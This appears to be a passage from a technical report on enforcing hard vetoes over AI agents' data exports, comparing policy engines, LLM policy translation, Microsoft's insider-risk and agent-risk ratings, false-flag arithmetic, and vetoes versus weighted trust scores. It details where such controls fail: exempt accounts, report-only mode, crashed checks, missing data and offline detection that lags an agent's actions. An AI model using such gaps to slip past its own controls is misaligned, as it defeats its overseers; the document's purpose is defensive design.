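Joshi and colleagues are right that neither Cedar nor Rego has built-in obligations. Cedar returns a decision, the policies that determined it and any errors. Policy authors can attach notes, but according to the documentation for Cedar's Go version, these have no effect on evaluation. Rego is more flexible than the "flat allow/deny" label suggests, because Open Policy Agent can return any structured data as its decision. A Rego rule could allow an export and also return "notify the security chief within 60 seconds". The company would have to build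 the software that tracks the notice, but AgenticRei also tracks its obligations in a separate component, so the gap between Rego and AgenticRei is smaller than Joshi and colleagues imply.

They say that Open Policy Agent (OPA) resolves conflicts between rules by the order in which it loads bundles of policies, which appears to be wrong. According to OPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "allow" and "deny" have no special meaning in Rego, and the policy's author states which one takes precedence. An older copy of the same page adds that the order of statements doesn't matter, and gives a four-line rule under which a denial overrides an allowance. When two sources define overlapping packages of rules, OPA's bundle-building tool reports an error instead of choosing between them.

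Cedar has a fixed principle that any applicable "forbid" policy beats every "permit" policy. AWS says it has proved this with automated reasoning, and has also proved that the order of policies makes no difference. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* confirms that each policy is independent of the others, so an author can't declare that one named rule outranks another, which AgenticRei allows. This limits a company with many layers of exceptions, but it is an advantage for a veto, because nobody can weaken the export rule by adding a permission elsewhere. A single exception is still easy to write, because a "forbid" policy can include an "unless" clause.

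Joshi and colleagues are partly right that people writing rules in Rego or Cedar must list every type of record or maintain a separate list. Cedar can test whether something belongs to a group, so the company could put its customer datasets in one group and write one rule for the group. Someone would have to add each new dataset to the group, but someone also has to classify each new dataset for AgenticRei. AgenticRei adds the ability to reason over published classifications, such as those for medicine and finance, which a company may not want to rebuild by hand.

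### When the risk status is missing

For a veto, how the engine handles missing data matters more than any of these differences. If the policy information point is down, a request can reach the engine without the employee's risk status. The company wants the rule to fail closed, meaning that the engine refuses the action when a required check fails or its result is unknown. The documentation shows that neither Rego nor Cedar does this automatically.

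Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, as a policy does when it refers to a missing attribute. If the skipped policy is the export veto, the ordinary permission for sales staff still applies and the export goes ahead. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because a single faulty policy could otherwise cause an application with a hundred working policies to deny every request. They point out that the application can read the list of errors and make a different decision. The company should therefore program its enforcement point to refuse an export whenever that list includes an error from the export veto.

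In Rego, a rule that denies exports when the status is not equal to "low" also does nothing if the status is missing. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that any expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, including "not equal" comparisons. The page shows the remedy, which is to set a default. If the status defaults to "unknown" and the rule denies everything outside an approved list, a missing status blocks the export.

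AgenticRei returns "default deny" after an exception, a timeout or a missing rule. But a missing fact about the employee may not cause any of these. The prohibition would probably fail to match, while the general permission for exports still matched. So a company should test this case in any engine by removing the employee's status from a request and checking that the export stops.

### Using a language model to translate policies

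A large company may have hundreds of written rules, and a language model could draft the conditions software can check far faster than the company's staff could. Two preprints from August 2026 give some idea of how well this works.

Kaewsawee and colleagues tested their system, PolicyKG, on five policy documents, totalling 81 pages, from the Asian Institute of Technology. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, with no extra training. The system splits the documents into sentences and has the model label each one as an obligation, permission, prohibition or none of these. The model then writes each rule as a logical formula, and ordinary code converts the formula into a check in SHACL, a standard language for validating data. PolicyKG extracted 443 rules from 1,663 sentences.

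It gave 86.9 per cent of the rules the right label, but its accuracy varied by type:

| Type of rule | Correctly labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 290 of 308 | 94% |
| Prohibition | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Permission | 49 of 75 | 65% |

The 14 mislabelled prohibitions are the most worrying part of this result for an organisation that wants vetoes. PolicyKG turns a prohibition into a check that something never occurs, and an obligation into a check that it occurs at least once. If the model mistook a prohibition for an obligation, the check would therefore require what the rule forbids.

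The model produced a well-formed formula for 79.2 per cent of the rules. Most of the failures involved long sentences or sentences that combined several rules, and PolicyKG translated these directly, without the formula. Kaewsawee and colleagues then tested 69 of the finished checks on example records. The checks' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866 out of a maximum of 1. The same project created the reference answers, the vocabulary and the checks, so an independent test might give a lower score.

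The language model labelled rules much less well when the wording was unfamiliar. Its F1 score, averaged over the types of rule, dropped from 0.810 to 0.370 on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Leases often grant permission with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model labelled these as obligations because of the word "shall". A much simpler statistical classifier, trained on labelled rules from the institute, reached 90.3 per cent accuracy on the institute's policies, beating the language model. When Kaewsawee and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of classifier on the leases, it did no better than the language model.

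The model also tends to invent names for data fields. For the export rule, it might get the logic right but test `insider_threat_level` when the field is named `insider_risk` in the company's database, so the test would never find a value. To prevent this, PolicyKG makes the model choose from a list of approved names. On 15 rules from the EU's data protection regulation, the list raised the number of exact matches from 1 to 11. Retrieving likely names for each rule did almost as well, with 9.

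*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) tests compiled rules on a working voice assistant for cars. At the start of a conversation, a language model compiles the carmaker's written policy into rules of seven types, including prohibitions and required actions. Only some of these become executable. If the software can't validate the details of a required action, it keeps the rule as advice.

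One rule requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20 per cent open when it turns on the air conditioning. Suppose the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent open. The software calculates what the car's state would be after the assistant's proposed actions, finds that the first two windows would still be open too far, and sends the draft back with the two missing commands. The rule is an obligation, but it needs no deadline, because the software checks for the closing commands before it releases anything.

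The test had 30 hidden tasks, each attempted three times.

| | With compiled rules and other checks | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All three attempts succeeded | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| At least one attempt succeeded | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Text processed per attempt | 362,000 tokens | 82,000 tokens |
| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The first row matters most for a rule that has to hold every time, but the improvement there is only one task out of 30. The figures describe the whole assistant rather than the quality of the translation, because the system also has 25 other fixed checks and a second model that reviews uncertain findings. Bouchekir and colleagues note that the checks find nothing when no compiled rule covers a task. If a check crashes, the software ignores it so that a faulty check can't block a good draft. That may suit an assistant whose main job is to be helpful,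 but a veto that worked this way would let an action through whenever its check crashed.

On this evidence, a language model can write a first draft of the export rule, but a person who knows the policy should review it before anyone relies on it. The company should then lock the approved version and test it on cases with known answers. For the export rule, these should include three employees whom the engine should refuse: one rated "high", one with no recorded status, and one who presents an approval for a different export.

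### Threats that the text of an action does not reveal

Even a perfectly translated rule can only test the facts it receives. *AgentTrust*, the preprint on intercepting agents' actions, includes an experiment on how much this matters. It separates threats visible in the text of an action, such as a command to delete an entire disk, from threats that depend on intent. In its clearest example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief use the same command to read a password from a server.

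The experiment first tested 170 fixed rules on 189 realistic actions that had not been used to write them. The rules gave the right verdict on 48 per cent. The preprint's author, an independent researcher, then wrote more rules for cloud systems, using separate development examples. Accuracy rose to 56 per cent, but all the gains came in categories where dangerous actions tend to contain recognisable text.

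| Category | Original rules | With added rules | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and secrets | 40% | 70% | 96–100% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |

*AgentTrust* concludes that no number of extra rules can separate harmful actions from harmless ones that look the same. Its experiment shows that one author failed to write better rules for a set of 189 actions, which doesn't prove that nobody could. The actions cover eight categories, with about two dozen in each, and the author weighted the set towards attacks that depend on intent. They are curated cases rather than live traffic, although a second person labelled them independently and largely agreed with the original labels.

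The explanation also has a problem, because a language model that reads only the command can't tell two identical commands apart either. So where the model did better, it must have used differences in the record that the fixed rules had missed, such as an unfamiliar destination or an unusually large query. In principle, someone could write rules for some of those differences.

The export rule partly avoids this problem because it checks the employee's recorded status as well as the action. But it does not detect intent, so it still blocks the flagged employee when she needs the data for an honest report, and allows the export when her unflagged colleague plans to sell the data. Whether the veto stops the right exports therefore depends on how accurately the security team assigns the flag.

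## Where an insider-risk flag comes from and how often it is wrong

A security team can set an insider-risk flag by hand, but many companies buy software that monitors how employees handle files and email and rates each person. In Microsoft's system, a Purview feature called Adaptive Protection assigns the ratings, and Entra, the sign-in service, can refuse access to anyone with a given rating. A company could use the same ratings to fill the status field that its export rule checks.

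### How an employee gets a risk level

Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* describes minor, moderate and elevated risk levels. The signals are records of what people do, such as emailing outsiders, copying files to a USB drive or downloading from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. An administrator chooses which activities count and how much of each is serious. The software then scores the activity, and a score from 67 to 100 is high severity.

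The software groups a day's activity of one kind into a single "insight". If an employee downloads ten files from SharePoint in one day and the software rates this as high severity, she has one insight, not ten. She would need two more high-severity insights to reach the elevated level. The built-in definitions offer two routes to each level:

| Level | Through activity | Through alerts |
|---|---|---|
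| Elevated | At least three high-severity sequences (chains of related steps, such as downloading files and then emailing them out) | A high-severity alert |
| Moderate | At least two high-severity activities that move data out | A medium-severity alert |
| Minor | At least one such activity | A low-severity alert |

An alert can count towards an employee's risk level as soon as the software generates it, or only once an analyst has confirmed it. Under the built-in definitions a generated alert is enough, so an employee can reach the elevated level before any person has looked at her case. If several policies produce alerts of different severity about her, the most severe one determines her level.

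By default, the software looks back over seven days of activity, and the level it assigns also lasts seven days. Administrators can set either period to anything from 5 to 30 days. If the employee meets the conditions again while she has the level, the software extends it. The level ends early if an analyst dismisses the alert, closes the case or expires the level by hand. A company can stop the level from ending automatically when an alert is dismissed or a case is closed.

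### How the level becomes a block

Conditional Access is Entra's system of if-then rules for granting access. Microsoft announced the general release of its insider-risk condition in 2024. Microsoft's recommended template blocks any user at the elevated risk level from all resources. This is much broader than the export rule, because an employee would lose her email and calendar as well as her exports. Purview's data loss prevention policies are narrower. They can stop her from sharing sensitive data while she carries on with other work, and administrators can choose a warning, or a block that she can override, instead of a full block.

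Microsoft recommends exempting emergency ("break-glass") accounts from the policy in case it is badly written and locks out every administrator. It recommends exempting service accounts too, because they run automated jobs and belong to no particular person. The template also excludes some external users, including those from service providers. These exclusions are sensible for keeping a business running, but an insider who can get into an exempt account escapes the veto. A policy aimed at people may also miss an agent that signs in under its own identity.

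The template starts in report-only mode, in which Entra records what the policy would have done but blocks nobody, so the company has no veto until an administrator switches the policy on. Administrators can see how many people the policy would affect and catch obvious mistakes, such as a block on the whole finance team at the end of the quarter. They can't tell from this mode how many of the flagged people are real risks, because that requires someone to investigate them. Adaptive Protection's quick setup also creates its blocking policies in report-only or test mode, so a company could complete the setup and wrongly assume it was already blocking people.

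### The same arrangement for agents

Microsoft has built a parallel condition for AI agents, which it still labelled a preview in May 2026. Microsoft's template blocks every agent identity rated high risk from accessing any resource, and it again starts in report-only mode.

The rating comes from comparing each agent with its own normal activity. Microsoft lists six detections that can contribute:

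- the agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use
- it signs in far more often than usual
- it tries and fails to reach resources it isn't authorised to use
- it signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky
- its activity matches a known pattern of attack
- an administrator confirms that someone has compromised it

All six are "offline" detections, meaning that Entra makes them after the activity, not during it. An agent could therefore finish an export before its rating changed. After investigating, an administrator can confirm the compromise, which sets the risk to high, or confirm that the agent is safe, which sets the risk to none and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk also clears it, but similar activity can raise it again.

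Legitimate agents could trigger a detection by behaving unusually. For example, a sales agent that starts work on a new dataset is using unfamiliar resources, and one that prepares quarterly reports may sign in far more often in the last week of the quarter. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* claims that its policy blocks only agents that behave anomalously and that "legitimate agents are unaffected", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

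Microsoft describes agent risk as the likelihood that an agent is compromised, so it also measures something different from insider risk. A company that relied on the agent-risk condition alone would probably allow the export in the example, because only the employee is under suspicion.

### An absolute block on an uncertain flag

The export rule allows no exceptions once an employee's status is "elevated", but that status usually depends on whether a score reaches a threshold. Suppose two employees each moved data three times in a week, and the software scored one at 66 each time and the other at 67. They behaved almost identically, but only the second reaches the elevated level and is blocked from exporting data. The company's access rule doesn't use the score directly, but it relies on a flag that does, and the people who wrote the rule are less likely to notice the uncertainty there.

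This also gives whoever sets the thresholds some control over the rule. If too many people have a risk level, Microsoft suggests requiring more severe activity or counting only confirmed alerts, and the reverse if too few do. Either change alters who may export customer data without anyone editing the export rule, so the chief information security officer, who owns that rule, should also approve changes to the thresholds. Severity settings elsewhere can have the same effect. Microsoft warns that if administrators label too many events "high", such as refused attempts to open a file, truly risky behaviour becomes harder to pick out.

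Other flags record a decision. When a manager with the authority to suspend an employee enters a suspension, the employee is suspended. The allegation behind it may be false, but a rule against exports by suspended staff depends only on the suspension. Similarly, when the legal department places a legal hold on certain files, ordering the company to preserve them, a rule can forbid agents to delete them. These flags can still be wrong if someone picks the wrong employee from a list or forgets to lift a hold when a lawsuit ends, but the company can find such clerical errors by checking its own records.

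Some flags combine a fact with a prediction. Microsoft lets administrators assign the elevated risk level to anyone with a resignation date in the human resources system. The company can easily verify the date, but treating everyone who resigns as an elevated risk is a prediction, and it will be wrong for most of them if most leavers take nothing. A company that wants to restrict leavers could write a rule that tests the resignation date directly. Employees would then know why they had lost access, and the company would not have to label them a risk.

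An analyst's confirmation also makes a score more like a decision. Confirmation takes the analyst's time, and the export can still happen while the case waits in the queue.

### How many flags are right

When real insiders are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false flags. Take a company with 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are real insiders. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the insiders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

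true flags = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false flags = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of flags that are right = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About 109 people lose their exports, and about 100 of them are not insiders. Honest staff outnumber insiders by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than a high detection rate among ten people. In general, if b is the share of staff who are insiders, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate:

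share right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Catching every insider would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8 to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise that share from 8 to about 47 per cent.

One way to cut false flags is to require a second check before a flag takes effect. Suppose this check confirms 80 per cent of correct flags and 5 per cent of false ones.

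| | Real insiders | Everyone else | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 9,990 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 7.2 | about 5 | 59% |

Most of the remaining flags are now correct, and only about five honest employees have their exports blocked. But the company misses about three of its ten insiders, while the detector alone missed one. That may be a bad trade-off for a veto meant to prevent a serious leak.

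The improvement also depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that the people whom the detector wrongly flags are no more likely than other honest staff to fail the second check. This is doubtful if both checks use the same logs, because an employee whose job involves moving large files may fail both for the same reason. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the detector's false flags, only about 13 per cent of the final flags would be right.

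A false flag leads to a false veto, meaning a block on a harmless action, only if the flagged employee asks an agent for something the rule blocks. If one in ten of the 100 wrongly flagged employees asks for a harmless export during the week, the rule produces ten false vetoes. The proportion could be much higher than one in ten, because software that looks for unusual movements of data will tend to flag people whose jobs involve moving data, and they are also the most likely to want exports. A true flag can lead to a false veto too, since a real insider also makes ordinary requests.

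The share of honest staff who have been falsely flagged grows over time. If a fresh, random 1 per cent of them were falsely flagged each week, about 41 per cent would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice the same heavy users of data would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often.

The calculation also depends on who counts as a real insider risk. If the company wants to stop careless mistakes as well as theft, far more than 10 of its 10,000 staff may qualify, and a larger share of its flags will be right. A flag that is probably wrong may still justify a block, depending on the harm at stake and how easily the employee can challenge it.

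### Requiring several kinds of evidence

Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, build a version of the second check into the detector. Their preprint describes a system that collects logs and gives each user a risk score. The score draws on departures from the user's own habits, comparison with colleagues in similar roles, evidence from email, and software's guesses about what the user is trying to do. The system confirms an alert only if all three of these conditions hold:

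- the risk score is above the user's threshold
- the evidence is of at least two different kinds
- the weights of that evidence add up to at least 2.5

One burst of downloads therefore can't confirm an alert, however large it is. Downloads followed by a suspicious email might.

The alert threshold, which is the risk score needed to trigger an alert, rises with the user's trust score. Trust starts at 0.7, so the starting threshold is 4.0 + 1.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 4.24, for ordinary staff and 1.2 points higher for administrators. Each false alarm raises a user's trust by 0.05, so someone who has been wrongly flagged needs a higher risk score to be flagged again. But this also lets the most trusted users reach the highest risk scores without triggering an alert, and a damaging insider may well be one of them.

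Kausar and colleagues tested several versions in a simulated organisation of 42 people, eight of them malicious. Each result is an average over ten runs of 240 time steps.

| | Basic rules and scores | More signals, no evidence gate | With the evidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who were insiders | 41% | 63% | 97% |
| Insiders detected | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| False confirmed alerts per run | 33.7 | 49.3 | 0.2 |
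| Average time to detection | 20 steps | 16 steps | 53 steps |

Adding signals without the gate found every insider but increased false alerts. The gated version nearly eliminated false alerts, but it missed some insiders and took more than three times as long to confirm the others. The drop in false alerts can't be attributed to the gate alone, because this version also compares people with their peers and ignores routine activity. Another version, with a trained email classifier, produced no false alerts and found 90 per cent of the insiders, but took 83 steps on average.

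The 97 per cent would be far lower in the company of 10,000, where only 0.1 per cent of people are malicious, against 19 per cent in the simulation. Across all ten runs, the gated version wrongly flagged two people out of 340 chances, a false-flag rate of about 0.6 per cent. With that rate and the same detection rate, the company would get about 8 true flags and 59 false ones, so only about 12 per cent would be right. Larger simulations looked better. With 1,000 people, the system raised one false confirmed alert, and at that rate just under half of the company's flags would be right. However, only one of the three runs at that size finished.

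Kausar and colleagues also tried the method on CERT r4.2, a widely used synthetic set of office logs covering 252 users over 501 days. The system found 81 per cent of the insiders, and 58 per cent of the users it flagged were insiders, which was still better than the basic version's 33 per cent. Neither test used logs from a real company, and the researchers call their simulation results evidence of feasibility. They recommend a fast block or an extra sign-in check for the riskiest actions, and using the slower confirmed alerts to guide investigators. A company that let only confirmed alerts trigger its export veto would often start blocking exports after the data had gone.

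### What personnel security knows about insiders

A real company can't do the base-rate calculation with much confidence, because it doesn't know how many insiders it has. It can learn how many flags were right by investigating the people it flagged, but it can't easily count the insiders it missed, so any figure for its detection rate is partly a guess.

Personnel security, which tries to protect organisations from their own trusted staff, has faced this problem for decades. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust through potentially harmful behaviour. They note that capable insiders hide what they do, so organisations systematically underestimate insider activity and treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is happening. Practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider. Some personality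 traits, such as narcissism, are associated with a slightly higher risk, but screening for those traits would mostly flag honest people, for the same reason that the detector does.

Martin and Mercer divide the main protective measures into those used before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, and those used afterwards, such as monitoring and confidential reporting by colleagues. Most known insiders turned harmful after they joined, so even organisations with good vetting need monitoring. This is a reason to use a flag that can change over time, even if it is often wrong.

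They argue that some of this applies to AI systems, and that their definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". An AI system has no criminal record or work history to check, but an organisation can read the developer's documentation and test the system before granting it access. The organisation can run thousands of automated tests on a language model, far more than a job applicant would tolerate. Monitoring carries over more directly, as in Microsoft's agent-risk detections.

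Other parts apply poorly to AI systems. Good intentions are harder to define for an AI system than competence or consistency. Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, and Martin and Mercer say no comparable body of knowledge exists for AI systems. They call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI systems. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It gives good reasons to monitor agents but doesn't estimate how often an agent's risk flag would be right.

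### Missing, stale and unattributed flags

All of these errors assume that someone or something has assessed the employee. Often nobody has, and this is easy to overlook because Adaptive Protection gives most people no level at all. An employee may have no level for several reasons, which the company should record differently:

| Why the employee has no level | Status to record |
|---|---|
| The software assessed her recently and she met none of the conditions | None |
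| An analyst investigated and cleared her | None, with the analyst's name and the date |
| No monitoring policy covers her | Unknown |
| Her level expired and nothing has reassessed her since | Unknown |
| An administrator switched Adaptive Protection off, which resets every level | Unknown |

The compiled export rule refuses a request when the status is missing, but that protection is lost if the program that copies levels out of Purview writes "none" whenever it finds no level. The rule would then allow exports by people whom nobody had checked. The program must also translate the names of the levels. The rule allows exports only at "none" or "low", so if the program copied Microsoft's "minor" unchanged, the rule would block people at the lowest risk level.

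Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* warns that an agent outside the monitoring policies produces no risk signal even while it is leaking data, so it looks the same as an agent operating normally. According to Microsoft, Purview automatically monitors agents hosted on two of its own platforms, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. If a company runs agents elsewhere, a lack of alerts doesn't by itself show that they have behaved safely. Microsoft also says that Entra allows every agent's request for access unless the company has set up a policy that blocks agents it hasn't approved.

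A flag can also be out of date. Microsoft now reassesses activity every few hours rather than once a day, as before, but an agent can export a dataset in seconds. After a company turns on Adaptive Protection, risk levels and blocks can take up to 36 hours to appear, or 72 with the quick setup. A new level may not take effect immediately, because Microsoft checks Conditional Access rules when it issues or renews an access token, the temporary pass that lets software use a resource. Some resources can react sooner to certain events.

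A flag can also expire too soon. In the export example, the security team flagged the employee a week before her request. If her risk level had come from Adaptive Protection with the default settings, it would have expired at about the time she asked for the data, without anyone deciding that she was safe. The company should therefore store the expiry date with the flag and have someone review the case before that date.

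Unattributed flags, which don't record who or what set them and why, can also put the blame on the wrong party. Suppose the sales agent works under the employee's account and downloads 300 files in an afternoon. If the logs show only her name, the software may rate her as a risk for the agent's work. Conversely, Entra may raise an agent's risk because the agent signed in for a risky user. If the flag doesn't record that reason, the agent may be blocked for every other employee it serves, and an investigator will look for a fault in the agent that isn't there.

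If the export rule treats "unknown" as a reason to refuse, it will block staff who aren't monitored. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 staff are contractors whom no monitoring policy covers. The rule will block all 200, about twice as many people as the detector wrongly flags. The company can avoid most of these refusals by monitoring the contractors before it switches on the veto, or by having a manager approve their exports until they are monitored.

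## Combining a veto with a trust score

The employee in the running example has the status "elevated insider risk", and her agent has a history score of 0.95. If the company has no separate veto and relies on the weighted formula, even the highest insider risk lowers the total by only 0.1. Her request scores 0.88, which is above the 0.7 threshold, so the export runs.

Now suppose a second employee asks for the same export. Nobody has flagged him, but his agent has a history score of only 0.70.

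| Signal | Weight | Flagged employee, agent's history 0.95 | Unflagged employee, agent's history 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Identity assurance | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Runtime integrity | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 − insider risk | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| **T** | | **0.88** | **0.88** |

Any rule based only on T must treat these two requests alike. Both exports run if the threshold is below 0.88, and neither runs if it is 0.88 or higher. The company wants to stop the first and allow the second, but the total doesn't show which request lost points for insider risk and which for a mediocre agent. A separate veto can distinguish them because it checks the employee's status before the scores are added up.

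### Four formulas on the same two requests

Let v be 1 when the export rule's condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The company could combine v with T in several ways:

| Method | Allow the export if | Flagged employee | Unflagged employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | T > 0.7 | 0.88, allowed | 0.88, allowed |
| Veto first, score second | v = 0 and T > 0.7 | Blocked | 0.88, allowed |
| Multiplication by zero | (1 − v) × T > 0.7 | 0, blocked | 0.88, allowed |
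| Cap on the score | min(T, c) > 0.7, where c is 0.5 if v = 1 and 1 otherwise | 0.50, blocked | 0.88, allowed |

The last three give the same answers here, but they break in different ways when somebody changes the system around them.

When the veto runs first, the engine never compares the flagged employee's score with the threshold, so changing the weights or the threshold can't allow her export. The score still matters for everyone else. If an unflagged employee's agent scores 0.6, the engine blocks the export because the score is below the threshold, and the log can record whether the veto or the score was the reason.

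Multiplication is safe only if the result is compared directly with the threshold. If another team later averages it with a department-wide score of 0.98, giving the department a weight of 0.8, the flagged request scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.78, and the export runs. The method also fails if somebody replaces the yes-or-no v with the insider-risk estimate itself, because an agent's good history can then again offset doubts about the employee. At an estimated risk of 0.25, an agent with a history of 0.95 scores about 0.72 and passes, while one with a history of 0.70 scores about 0.64 and doesn't.

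A cap is useful when different actions have different thresholds. If looking up a single customer requires a score of only 0.4, a flagged employee capped at 0.5 can still look up a phone number but can't export the dataset. *AgentAudit* similarly caps its total after a severe failure. But the cap blocks exports only while it is no higher than the export threshold. If somebody lowers that threshold to 0.45 to reduce complaints, the cap stops blocking exports even though nobody edited the veto.

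### Partial vetoes in ELECTRE

Decision analysts have also studied conditions that should carry increasing weight until they become absolute. Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed ELECTRE, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, in France from the 1960s onwards. Some versions include a partial veto. The calculation for the export has three steps.

1. Compare the request with a reference standard, and add up the weights of the criteria on which it meets the standard. The total, C, is called the concordance.
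2. For each criterion that it fails, compute a discordance d. This is 0 for a small shortfall and 1 once the shortfall reaches a veto threshold, with a straight line in between.
3. Reduce C for every criterion where d is larger than C:

credibility = C × (1 − d) / (1 − C)

If several criteria have a d larger than C, the calculation multiplies C by (1 − d) / (1 − C) for each of them. The company allows the request if the credibility is at least 0.7.

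Suppose the standard requires a history of at least 0.70, near-perfect identity and runtime checks, and an insider risk of at most 0.2. Discordance on insider risk rises from 0 at a risk of 0.2 to 1 at a risk of 0.8. The unflagged employee's request meets all four criteria, so its credibility is 1. For the agent with a history of 0.95, the result depends on the employee's risk:

| Insider risk | C | d | Credibility | Result |
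|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | none | 1.00 | Allowed |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Allowed |
| 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Blocked |
| 0.80 or more | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 | Blocked |

Above a risk of 0.8, nothing else about the request matters. Below 0.8, good values elsewhere still make some risk tolerable. With C at 0.9, the partial veto has no effect until the risk passes 0.74. If the agent had also narrowly missed the runtime standard, C would be 0.7 and the partial veto would begin at 0.62.

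This could suit a company with a reliable, finely graded estimate of risk. It suits the export rule less well, because the security team has assigned a status and the policy bases a prohibition on it. The company would also have to choose and justify two more thresholds.

### Excluding a reason and outweighing it

The formulas don't show whether a veto differs from a very heavy weight, but a distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz helps. Most reasons count for or against an action, and people weigh them against each other. In the 1970s, Raz argued that there are also exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

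One of his examples is a woman who hears of an investment late in the evening and has to decide that night whether to make it. She is tired after a long day and doesn't trust her judgement, so she declines to decide. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, however favourable, even though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

Raz thought that orders and rules work on both levels. An order gives a soldier a reason to do as he is told and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against it. The company's export rule can be read the same way. It is a reason against the export, and it is also a reason for whoever makes the decision to disregard the agent's good record. The record of eighteen clean tasks is still accurate and may matter for some other decision, but it can't be used in this one.

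Exclusion has limits, which Raz called the scope of the exclusionary reason. The export rule excludes the agent's record and the convenience of the sales team, but not an approval by the legal department, because the rule lists that as an exception. Under outweighing, every consideration goes into the same total, so an approval would add points, and enough good behaviour could in principle add as many.

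Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, disagreed with how Raz drew the distinction. He argued that some of these higher-level reasons change the weight of other reasons rather than removing them altogether. The difference matters for software because an exclusion still holds if the scoring later changes. A penalty might then be outweighed, even if it was large enough to produce the same decisions as an exclusion in every case so far.

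### When a weighted sum and a set of vetoes agree

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out exactly when the two agree, at least for yes-or-no signals. The preprint proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a policy that links evidence about an agent to what the agent may do next. Its core is a set of gates, each of which returns 1 for pass, 0 for fail or a third value for "unknown". The permission rule has two parts:

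permit = (the policy has selected "act" as the next step) and (every applicable gate returns 1)

A single 0 or "unknown" blocks the action. The first part is needed because, even when every gate is passed, the policy may require the agent to check something again or hand the task to a person. In one of the preprint's illustrations, an agent preparing a medication order finds that the patient's medication list is out of date. It must refresh the list, and the next step after that is a clinician's review rather than placing the order.

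Whoever writes the policy can leave out a gate that doesn't apply, but must record the reason. Scores are still used for monitoring and routing work. Low confidence may reduce what the agent can do, but no level of confidence lets it skip a gate.

The rival rule adds up risk signals m₁, m₂ and so on with positive weights, and permits the action if the total stays below a refusal threshold τ:

permit if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … < τ

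This is a risk score, so higher is worse, the reverse of T. Zabolotnii took the example weights from the documentation of a company that sells evaluation software. The documentation's introductory example uses weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. If the software assigns an 85 per cent probability that a message is asking for someone's credentials, that adds only 0.38 to the total, and without other signals the message goes through. The vendor's more detailed guide sets a separate threshold for each hazard, so the vendor evidently knows the difference between a combined score and separate thresholds, but it doesn't use separate thresholds everywhere.

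The proof assumes that each signal is either 0 or 1, that both rules use the same detectors, and that each detector fires alone in at least one case. Under these conditions, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the refusal threshold is positive and no greater than the smallest weight.

If no detector fires, the total is 0 and both rules permit the action. If at least one fires, the gates refuse the action and the total is at least as large as the smallest weight, so the score also refuses if the threshold is no greater than that weight. If the threshold is greater than some detector's weight, then when only that detector fires, the total is below the threshold and the score permits an action that the gates refuse.

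With the vendor's weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or less for each detector to be able to block an action on its own. At 0.6, no single detector can do so. A weighted sum matches a set of vetoes only when its settings prevent the other detectors' results from offsetting one detector's objection.

The result also clarifies the export example. Requiring T to exceed 0.7 means requiring the sum of the weighted shortfalls to stay below 0.3. The smallest weight is 0.1, so the company would have to raise the threshold to 0.9 for the formula to veto every flagged employee. But T's signals aren't yes-or-no, and at 0.9 the formula would also refuse the unflagged employee with the mediocre agent.

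Changing the weights works better, but the result depends on how risk is recorded. If the company raised the weight of insider risk to 0.3 and cut history to 0.2, the flagged request would score 0.69 and the unflagged one 0.94, and a threshold of 0.7 would separate them. So a weighted sum can imitate this particular veto. But if somebody recorded "elevated" as a risk of 0.7 instead of 1, the flagged request would score 0.78 and pass, and nothing in the formula would show the person making that change that they had also removed the veto.

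### What Zabolotnii's tests found

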